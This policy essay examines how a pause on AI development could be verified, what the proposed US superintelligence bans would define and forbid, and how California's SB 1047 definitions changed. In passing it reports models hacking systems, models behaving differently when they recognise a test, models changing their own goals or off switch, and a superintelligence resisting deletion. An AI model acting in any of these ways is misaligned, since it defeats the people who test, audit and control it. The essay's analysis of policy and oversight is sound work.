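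To re-run work, inspectors would install network taps that copy the data passing between chips. A computer that both sides trust would then repeat a sample of the declared jobs and compare the results. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot system on a single rack of H200s, which it describes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Scher and Thiergart suggest the cruder method of restricting the flow of data in and out of small groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could still send text to customers but could not usefully join a large training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

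A complete halt to training would be easier to check than a limit on it. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) explains that under a complete halt, inspectors need to confirm only that chips are running approved models. If some training is allowed, they must also check that each run stays within the rules, which is harder. Supporters of the nuclear freeze also argued that a total halt would be easier to check than a quota. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference may come to look more alike, which would weaken any method that relies on telling them apart.

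### Company records

Companies could also keep accounts of how they use their computing power. Inspectors would check the declared jobs, then see whether enough unexplained chip-hours remained for a forbidden run. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies start by publishing audited reports of how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and customers.

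Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe the database that such reports would need. They think the basic version would be too easy to cheat during a slowdown, but that extra safeguards could hold the error to about 6 per cent. That would be accurate enough for their example, in which a company cuts research on new capabilities from 66 to 20 per cent of its compute, but far too inaccurate for a ban on runs above 10^25 operations. For a company with 100,000 chips, 6 per cent is 6,000 chips, nearly twice as many as such a run needs.

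### What staff could reveal

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines these methods into six layers. Three are technical: security features inside chips, network taps, and outside sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The layers are largely independent, so an engineer could still expose a cheat who had fooled the power meter.

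Baker and colleagues concluded that each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own, but warned that states could probably evade the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress. Governments could start using the human layers sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small group of loyal staff. They considered only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, a range that just includes the 3,200-chip example and excludes the 320-chip one.

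Money might persuade insiders to report violations of a halt. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He suggests that governments could also offer asylum to informants and their families.

### The hardest case: research

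Scher asks how governments could check the MIRI draft's restrictions on research, but leaves open which research to ban. He cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers developed about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually want to test its discoveries on a big cluster, and inspectors would be watching most of those. Scher recommends that inspectors review the code for training on monitored chips and look for unfamiliar methods, which could reveal a hidden laboratory that no satellite had found. This check would miss a team with enough chips of its own to run large tests.

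It is one of 28 measures in his catalogue. Some have long precedents, such as the resident inspectors whom American regulators have stationed at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Others are less reassuring. Lie detectors are unreliable, and no country has ever invoked the Chemical Weapons Convention's provision for inspecting any site at short notice. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be the best way to find secret projects, while software could screen code at known companies.

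Scher estimates that the relevant researchers number in the tens of thousands, which is few enough to monitor for now. If AI systems take over the research, though, a secret project may need only chips and a copy of a capable model, with no staff to interview. Scher also acknowledges that governments could use the same monitoring for political repression. That risk is a serious drawback for a demand that has to win public support, and counting chips in a data centre carries much less of it.

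### Why time runs against a pause

Detection is useful only if it comes early enough for the other side to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. Both stop improving their AI but continue safety research and keep adding chips, doubling their computing power every six months.

At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. That is longer than its six-month lag because it would at first progress mostly by absorbing the leader's methods, and it would have less to absorb as the gap closed. Two years into the pause, the gap would still be six months, but a secret programme would start with 16 times as many chips. It would catch up in 5.7 months, so the leader would have less than half as long to detect the programme and respond.

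Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter cheating. In his example, each country gets a value of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A successful cheat gets 3.2, and one caught in time ends up in a race. If *p* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating does not pay when

1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*) ≤ 2.5

A 32 per cent chance of detection is therefore enough. Harold Brown had similarly argued that the odds of detecting Soviet cheating need not be high. But as the time available shrinks, inspectors must work faster to keep the same odds, and that costs more. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding a race. On Gan's assumed costs, monitoring reaches that limit when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months.

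| Months into the pause | Months needed to catch up secretly | Monitoring needed, as a share of what each country would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 57% |
| 12 | 8.6 | 80% |
| 18 | 7.1 | 97% |
| 24 | 5.7 | 120% |

The limit comes at month 18.9. Gan wrote the paper partly to test Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a five-year pause.

The date is much less certain than it looks, because Gan chose the values and costs as illustrations. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the two countries would never sign. If the country behind had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, which is also too fast for an agreement at the original monitoring cost. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive, although in Gan's example the leader would still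 reach the most advanced AI first.

The date is less certain than the general point that a breach becomes quicker to carry out if chips keep accumulating during a pause. A treaty could slow the accumulation by limiting chip production as well as training. The AI researcher David Krueger went further in testimony to Canada's Parliament, published by openparliament.ca, and said the most robust way to stop AI development would be to stop building the chips. That demand is short, and outsiders could check it at a handful of factories, but it would also stop the supply of chips for every harmless use of AI.

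### Inspectors now or instruments later

Seismographs could pick up a nuclear test from another continent, and governments could use satellites to count missile silos without anyone's permission. Satellites can still find the largest data centres, but no instrument abroad can record what the chips inside are calculating. Inspectors would need access to the sites to learn that, as they would have needed it to check for underground nuclear tests in the early 1960s.

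Some advocates think access would be enough to verify a halt. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. They would read internal messages, code and computing logs, question staff and walk through the data centres. The companies already collect most of this information for their own use. The article compares the plan to the way American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades.

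That comparison leaves out what the inspectors would learn. Inspectors who read an AI company's code and messages could learn how to build its models, a risk that counting warheads does not carry. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that each gain in assurance may expose valuable secrets, and that better tools for analysing the data would increase both the assurance and the exposure. AI Frontiers replies that rival states can already steal most of these secrets through spies and hacking. Even if they can, a government could refuse to hand over the rest, especially if its military used the same data centres.

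Daley suggests a more modest bargain without a cap, in which the two countries declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Each would at least have warning of what the other was doing. But he doubts that a country with a commanding lead would agree even to that.

Scher and Thiergart's position lies between these views. They think governments could verify many kinds of agreement soon if they were willing to allow physical inspections, but that most of the less intrusive methods need years of research. Without those methods, governments could still order data centres to switch off. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching them off. Inspectors can easily check that a known data centre is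 idle, but an idle data centre cannot serve customers. Better monitoring would let data centres serve customers during the pause, which would make the pause much easier to accept.

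## Can superintelligence or a dangerous capability be banned if no one agrees what it is?

Even if inspectors could account for every AI chip in the world, they would still be measuring computing power, only a proxy for what worries campaigners. Several recent campaigns have therefore asked governments to ban the dangerous result itself.

More than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning uses or capabilities of AI that they would forbid whatever the benefits. Governments would choose the lines, though the organisers suggested some. A few suggestions concern decisions, such as putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons, which a government can order its own officers not to do. Others concern abilities, such as copying itself without permission, and somebody would have to test AI systems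 for those.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which followed in October, set two conditions for lifting a ban, "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". Governments would have to decide which scientists count, how many must agree, and whether buy-in means a poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament. But this vagueness helps the campaigners, because the ban remains as long as people disagree about whether the conditions have been met, and whoever wants to build superintelligence has to persuade the others.

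*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) calls for "keeping humans in charge" of AI. Its supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. Groups this different can agree on a general aim more easily than on a law. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence that September, another supporter, the Alliance for Secure AI, praised them but did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

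The argument for all these demands is that limits should target the danger itself. A compute threshold misses a small model that learned its skills from a large one, and regulators have to keep revising the threshold as algorithms improve. A ban on a dangerous ability would cover any model that had it, however it was built. Heim and Koessler's work on compute thresholds supports this argument in principle, though not on ease of measurement.

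### Two definitions in one month

Sanders and Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The Senate version is S. 5493. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that a British bill also seeks a ban.

The definition of superintelligence changed during those three weeks. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied the ban to systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and to any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The bill itself sets a higher bar. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.

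Suppose testers choose 100 mental tasks, and a model beats people at 45, equals them at 15 and does worse at 40. A ban using the summary's definition would probably cover the model, because it matches or exceeds people at 60 tasks, which is a broad range. A ban using the bill's definition would not, because the model beats people at fewer than half. The Statement on Superintelligence describes even stronger AI, which significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

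Testers could change the result by changing the list. If they split mathematics into algebra, geometry and statistics, a model that is good at mathematics would gain two extra points without improving. They would also have to choose which people to compare the model with, since it may draft better contracts than the average adult but worse ones than a good lawyer.

The choice of definition already matters for existing models. OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means AI that equals human reasoning. A prosecutor could have quoted him as evidence under the "match or exceed" definition, but under the bill's definition would need to show that Astra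 beats people at most things.

The word "superintelligence" has also become less useful as a slogan. Tewari (2026), in *Why Rebranding AI as “Superintelligence” is Dumb*, writes that on 29 September President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Trump had complained that "artificial" makes AI "sound fake". The change would not affect a statute with its own definition, but voters who hear officials use the term for ordinary software may think a ban would cover that software too. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, objects to the vocabulary on both sides, arguing that it distorts people's understanding of the technology and misdirects public concern.

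Under a separate test for danger, the bill would ban any system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, regardless of how it compares with people on ordinary tasks. This definition matches the danger as closely as any could, but nobody could safely complete the test.

### Six warning signs

Sanders and Casar tried to catch dangerous systems earlier by also banning what their bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Del Schlangen explained in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026 that the bill lists six of these traits, which "could lead to" superintelligence. No one could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed even one of them, and a company's purely internal use would count as deployment.

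The table takes five of the six, as Schlangen and Roll Call describe them, and suggests how a tester might look for each.

| Trait | A possible test | What a court would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Compare the pace of research with and without the system | How much is "greatly", and whether automating part of the work is enough |
| Getting round restrictions to hack into computers | Let the system attack a copy of a protected network | Whether breaking into a weak target counts |
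| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Compare people who use the system with people who have only books and the internet | How much extra help is too much |
| Deceiving humans | Look for false statements that help the system reach a goal | Whether bluffing in a game counts |
| Modifying its own functions | Watch whether the system changes its own code or settings | Whether editing its own saved instructions counts |

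Schlangen argues that the bill would outlaw models that leading companies already have. His best evidence is a press release in which the bill's sponsors said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both capabilities are on the list. People could debate whether current models "greatly" accelerate research, but he points out that "automate" has no such qualifier.

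A defender could answer that automating "the process" of AI research means automating all of it, which Anthropic said in 2026 its models could not yet do. That reading is possible, but it does not address hacking. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, so at least some existing models have that trait on any ordinary reading.

Sanders and Casar may well want to cover such models, since they think today's AI is dangerous. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. But the short demand is a poor guide to what the bill would do, because a voter who supports "ban superintelligence" may imagine a future machine, while the precursor clause would cover products already on sale.

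### Prison terms and a pause

Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Schlangen adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, so an engineer who ignored an obvious risk that a model fell under the ban could be guilty without meaning to break the law.

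Vague definitions are a bigger problem when penalties are severe, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not make clear what it forbids. A definition that only triggers a study can be looser. A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, also defines superintelligence, but for use in a government testing programme. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* explains that developers who deployed an advanced system without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day. They could avoid the fine by submitting their models for tests, even if no one agreed on what superintelligence was.

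The Sanders-Casar bill also includes a much easier demand to check. Stan reports that it would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, and developers would then need a charter from the department. An auditor with a company's records could check whether a system met the threshold. Anyone could see whether the department was fully staffed, though whether its rules were clear is more open to argument. A president could prolong the pause by leaving jobs unfilled, or shorten it by filling them quickly and issuing weak rules.

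### Marcus's objections and the supporters' replies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, opposed the bill the day it was announced, before its text was available. He wants an AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, even for several years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) called a permanent American ban on research into superhuman AI "too broad" and "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". He also thought the proposal was "naive about the complexities in benchmarking" and would let authoritarians "play games with the rules". Presumably he meant officials could decide that a company they disliked had crossed the line.

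The later text addresses little of this. It raised the threshold from matching people to beating them, but it kept the ban permanent and left the choice of benchmarks open. Sanders and Casar's bill does partly address foreign competition, since it would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere. American companies would still have to stop before any such agreement existed.

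Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, whose compute limits appeared among the treaty proposals. Aguirre would let developers continue with narrow tools and with systems "significantly below the current frontier". They could build systems of greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing an independent authority "with high assurance" that they could control them. Unlike a permanent ban, this gives companies a reason to solve the safety problem. But the terms are still vague. Someone has to decide what counts as "high assurance", and the "current frontier" moves whenever a company releases a better model.

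Some supporters of a ban accept that the definition is disputed. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a small petition to Congress, calls this "an argument for getting regulators in the room now". It cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who points out that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries experts have to interpret. He also warns that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act.

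Yampolskiy is right that a law can leave some cases unclear. The 1996 test-ban treaty does not define "explosion", and governments argue about very small ones, but nobody doubts that it covers a 50-kiloton blast. Experts have no equally clear example of superintelligence. His warning about timing is more persuasive, because it gives a reason to act before the definition is settled. It supports a precautionary pause or a licensing requirement better than it supports a criminal offence whose meaning prosecutors would have to work out later.

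Several employees of AI companies backed the bill anyway. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought superintelligence might go very well or very badly and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". People who see the risk this way may accept a law that bans too much.

### Banning self-improvement instead

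In November 2026 Casar posted a shorter demand, "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He then told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on the subject should be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, he referred to the existing bill. Schlangen found that the existing bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. For now, the skinny bill's meaning depends on the precursor clause about automating or accelerating research.

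Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a somewhat different ban. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, describes the Human Control Over AI Act from a summary Khanna gave CNBC. The act would ban recursive self-improvement and models that alter their main goals, containment or off switch "on their own". Companies could resume such work once federal safeguards were in place and a new agency had approved it. Independent auditors would work inside every leading company and report to the agency.

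Khanna's bill would also make it a crime for employees to disable safeguards, kill switches, logs or containment systems. This is one of the more checkable parts of these proposals, because disabling a kill switch happens at a particular time and may leave a record. The words "on their own" are harder to apply. A company could have AI design the next model and ask a person to approve each step with a click. The model would not have changed itself on its own, although the person might understand very little of what it did.

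Companies would have strong reasons to test the limits of either ban. A firm whose model outperformed its best researchers would want to automate its research, as the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* explains. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reported in September on leading companies' disclosures that AI was increasingly building the next version of itself.

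### What METR had to measure

METR's November estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic shows how hard it would be to enforce a ban on accelerating AI research. To estimate that the pace had roughly doubled, METR had to choose a baseline period, and it used March 2024 to October 2025. It also had to measure progress, and it relied on well-specified tasks, which leave out looser work such as deciding which idea to try next. Finally, it had to separate AI's contribution from the effects of extra chips.

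METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace means an increase of between 10 and 190 per cent. A prosecutor could use the higher figure to argue that Anthropic had "greatly" accelerated its research, and the company's lawyers could use the lower one to argue that it had hardly done so. Congress could specify a number, such as a doubling, but these estimates would fall on both sides of it.

AI research can also speed up without an intelligence explosion. Suppose AI cuts the time to build a new generation of models from 24 months to 12. If each further improvement is harder to find, the following generations may also take 12 months each, and research continues at double the old speed. But if every generation halves the time needed for the next, they take 12 months, then 6, then 3 and so on, and in principle all the later generations arrive within 24 months. A single doubling of speed is consistent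 with both. In July 2026 METR's Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a paper that modelled whether these feedback effects could sustain themselves. Anyone writing a ban on an intelligence explosion would have to answer the same question.

Evidence that is easier to collect tends to be weaker. In May METR reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR said the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty people have in judging such effects. In METR's own 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. Those tools are now old, but the result is still a reason to be wary of self-reports.

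Anthropic also had internal tests of its models' research ability. According to a thread quoted in *Wunan's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, the model scored near the maximum on all of them. Scores that high can show that a model has passed a certain level but not how far beyond it the model is. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic's case relied substantially on evidence the public could not see. Khanna's proposal would help with access, because auditors inside the company could examine that evidence, but they would still need Congress to tell them what level of acceleration broke the law.

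### What a capability test can prove

A good test can prove that a model has an ability. If a model breaks into a well-protected computer while testers watch, that shows it can hack.

A failed attempt proves much less, because the model may succeed with clearer instructions, better tools or more time. Performance also changes with spending, a subject covered in Cunningham's July survey of ways to measure AI agents, so a regulator would have to fix a budget before comparing a model with people. A little extra training may bring out an ability the test missed, a particular problem for any rule that covers systems someone could "easily" modify. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

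A prosecutor could therefore sometimes prove a breach, but even a careful company might be unable to prove that it had complied. Compliance with a nuclear test ban is easier to confirm, because if a working network of seismic stations detects no explosion, governments can be fairly sure that nobody has set off a large underground bomb.

Testers also can't find a forbidden ability until the developer has created it, and by then the developer may have been using it internally for weeks. Regulators could require tests at intervals during training and order a halt at the first warning sign, which is the best argument for the precursor clause. That would catch abilities that grow gradually, but it could miss those that appear between tests, or after training, when engineers connect the model to new tools.

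Sanders and Casar allowed for superintelligence being discovered only after it was built. Their new agency would "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence". Officials could delete a model if they knew where every copy was and the system could not interfere. But a system that met the bill's test, the ability to disempower humanity, might be able to prevent its deletion. The ban therefore has to work before such a system exists. Roll Call reports that the agency would have to make companies submit plans before development, but officials would have to predict from a plan what the finished model could do. The pause at 10^25 operations needs no such prediction, but it uses computation as a proxy for capability, which a ban defined by outcomes is supposed to avoid.

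## What did the fight over California's SB 1047 show about definitions?

In 2024 California's legislators spent almost seven months trying to define a dangerous AI model in terms that companies could follow and courts could apply. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 on 7 February. Both houses passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe and allowed the state's attorney general to sue those that did not. It would not have banned or licensed any model.

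### What the final bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version both houses passed, required a developer to secure a "covered model" against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol before training it. Before releasing the model, or using it for more than training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one. The bill also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

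SB 1047 covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. An H100 chip doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours to reach 10^26. At $2 an hour, the run would cost $139 million and the model would be covered, but at $1.40 it would cost $97 million and the model would be exempt. The cost test therefore exempted larger models as computing got cheaper, even though better algorithms were getting more out of each operation. A state agency could change the number of operations from 2027, but only the legislature could change the $100 million.

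SB 1047 defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of "comparable severity" counted too. The bill set a dollar threshold for damage but did not specify how many deaths counted as "mass casualties".

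"Full shutdown" meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model under the developer's control. "Reasonable care" came from negligence law, where it means the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. Courts were to consider how good the developer's protocol was, how faithfully the developer followed it, how rigorously the developer investigated risks, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers. If every leading company had a weak protocol, that comparison would have helped them all.

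Other duties were much easier to check. Developers had to publish a redacted protocol, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The protocol had to be specific enough for a third party to tell whether the developer had followed it.

### How the definitions changed

| Term | February | 5 June | Committee's June changes | Final bill, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
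| Covered model | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Same, but an agency may change the operations figure from 2027 | Same |
| When a fine-tuned copy becomes a new model | Never | Above 25% of the original's training compute | At 3 × 10^25 operations | At 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |
| Main safety standard | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a dangerous ability | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
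| Full shutdown | All copies held by any "person" | Copies held by the original developer or a computing cluster, with an exception for some licences | The covered model, plus derivatives the developer controls | Only what the developer controls |

Wiener's first draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), also covered smaller models if their developers could reasonably expect them to match a 10^26 model on common benchmarks. This would have kept the threshold from becoming outdated as quickly, but developers would have had to predict benchmark scores before training, and the draft did not name the benchmarks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended on 5 June, dropped the performance criterion and added the $100 million floor. Wiener said he added the floor to avoid accidentally covering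 start-ups.

A developer could also escape most of the duties by determining before training that its model would not have dangerous abilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "catch-22", because a developer could not test a model that did not yet exist. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed in *SB 1047* (2024) that the exemption was confusing, and the committee removed it. But the chamber exaggerated when it claimed that the rule would stop companies from training frontier models altogether, because a developer without the exemption could still train one if it took the required precautions.

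The committee's staff found several other faults in the drafting:

- A developer could copy its finished model onto other hardware and call the copy an exempt "derivative".
- The draft told developers to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models. The staff consulted a dictionary and concluded that this arguably required them only to try.
- The draft exempted harms that would have been almost as easy to cause without the model. That might have excused the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree, since the maker could have picked up a knife.

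Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, was harder to fix. Many small firms fine-tune models that Meta and others let anyone download. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, complained that companies have little control over a model after someone downloads it, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Legislators therefore needed to define the point at which responsibility passed to whoever had changed the model.

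They set the line at 3 × 10^25 operations, 30 per cent of the compute for the smallest covered model. The committee's staff doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much retraining. The staff cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's own statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Thirty per cent of 13 trillion is 3.9 trillion tokens, about 20 million times the amount that starts to change a model's behaviour, though such a change need not make the model dangerous.

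In July, Anthropic (2024) asked for a more "objective and predictable" threshold of $10 million or 10 per cent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. Wiener adopted the $10 million figure in August. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, said the change protected open-source developers. His *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* stressed that no agency could alter the figure. The new threshold would have changed little at first. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then reaching the existing threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million, three times the new minimum.

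The new wording also left a gap. The final bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy that someone had retrained for less to remove its safeguards was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* described a derivative as any copy or modified version, so the gap was probably a mistake. A court might have closed it, since developers still had to test for the risks of later modifications.

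Calvin also said that "reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance" because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. The change moved the test from how confident a developer can be about the result to what the developer did. Anthropic had asked for part of this change, proposing that courts weigh the quality of a company's protocol when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. It had also asked to drop a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and to end the penalty of perjury for false safety certifications. Wiener agreed to both.

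He did not accept all of Anthropic's requests, which had included 15 days to report incidents and no catch-all clause on critical harm. In August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It was still worried that auditors would have to check compliance with the whole bill, including its language about reasonable care. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but has to use judgement to decide whether it ran enough of them.

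### Who described the bill accurately

Supporters emphasised how few companies the bill would affect. Committee staff said the threshold was about ten times the compute of any existing model. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) noted that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had endorsed the bill, and that the large labs had already promised to do similar safety tests.

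Opponents worried about liability and uncertainty. DeepLearning.AI, computer scientist Andrew Ng's teaching company, asked in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* how developers could choose "appropriate" protections when leading researchers disagreed about what was appropriate. The word was in the bill and was never removed. Representative Zoe Lofgren objected that the standards the bill relied on did not yet exist. Wiener (2024) answered in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that federal guidance existed in draft and that waiting for complete clarity would mean never legislating.

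The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made the most detailed legal case. In a letter of 2 August, a16z (2024) correctly pointed out that the bill gave no definition of "reasonable assurance" except that it fell short of certainty. The firm was also right that the bill then set no minimum cost for fine-tuned models, although Wiener kept repeating that it covered only models costing over $100 million.

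But a16z was wrong that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The duties fell on developers, and someone who made small changes did not meet the definition of a developer. The firm also warned that three existing models already exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations, but it was comparing their total training compute with a limit on fine-tuning a model that was already covered. One of the three, Llama 3.1, was well below the 10^26 threshold and would not have been covered.

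Both sides had a point about the "kill switch". The February draft could be read as requiring developers to shut down copies on other people's computers. The committee limited the shutdown requirement to derivatives the developer controlled but, as a16z noticed, did not add the same limit for the covered model itself. The omission probably mattered little, because an unmodified download counted as a derivative. The final bill added the missing limit anyway.

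Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, was wrong to claim that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse, since perjury requires a deliberate lie. a16z's *SB 1047*, an interview with one of the firm's partners, made the more defensible claim that developers could be jailed for misrepresenting a model's abilities to the regulator. Company officers would have had to certify how likely their safeguards were to fail, which is hard to swear to. The August amendments removed the criminal penalties.

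In *Lies and deception*, the journalist Garrison Lovely accused a16z of also falsely claiming that developers had to prove their models could not possibly be used for harm. He wrote that the bill had only ever asked for reasonable assurance. This was true of the text when a16z made the claim, but the February draft had used stricter wording about excluding the possibility of harm.

Wiener made mistakes too. He told the investors in July that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe occurred, though the committee's text also allowed action against an imminent threat to public safety. He also said the bill applied to any company doing business in California, but a16z correctly replied that the bill's text contained no such condition.

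### Newsom's objection to size and cost

Newsom (2024) accepted that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But his veto message criticised the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give people a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

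Wiener replied, in a statement published by the California State Senate, that the governor was faulting the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Both criticisms can be true, because a threshold can cover some models it shouldn't and miss others it should cover. But Newsom left out the second stage of the test. Developers had to assess a model based on its size and cost, but whether they could release it depended on the risk of critical harm, which is close to the "actual risks" he wanted regulators to evaluate.

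None of the alternatives was clearly better. A test based on use, which Newsom and many business groups favoured, works well for a hospital or bank that knows what it is using AI for, but badly for a general chatbot that one user in a million asks for help with a weapon. It also doesn't cover a model that escapes before release. A test based on abilities would measure the danger more directly, but the February draft had already shown how hard it is to apply before training. Anthropic's original proposal avoided much of the problem by letting companies write their own protocols and making them share liability if a poor one contributed to a catastrophe, but courts would then have had to define "best practices" after people had died.

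The compute and cost test was among the clearest parts of the bill, because a developer could work out from its own plans and cloud prices whether the bill covered it. It was less clear what "reasonable care" required of a covered developer, and changing the threshold would not have clarified that.

### What California and New York passed instead

Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, counts later fine-tuning towards the total, and reserves the heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue is a weak indicator of danger, but it appears in a company's accounts and does not depend on the price of chips.

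Most of the difference is in the duties. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and issue a report with each new frontier model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in its 2025 analysis that the bill set no particular standard for the contents. Anyone can check whether a framework is on a company's website. But a weak framework can still satisfy the law, and the law does not forbid the release of a dangerous model.

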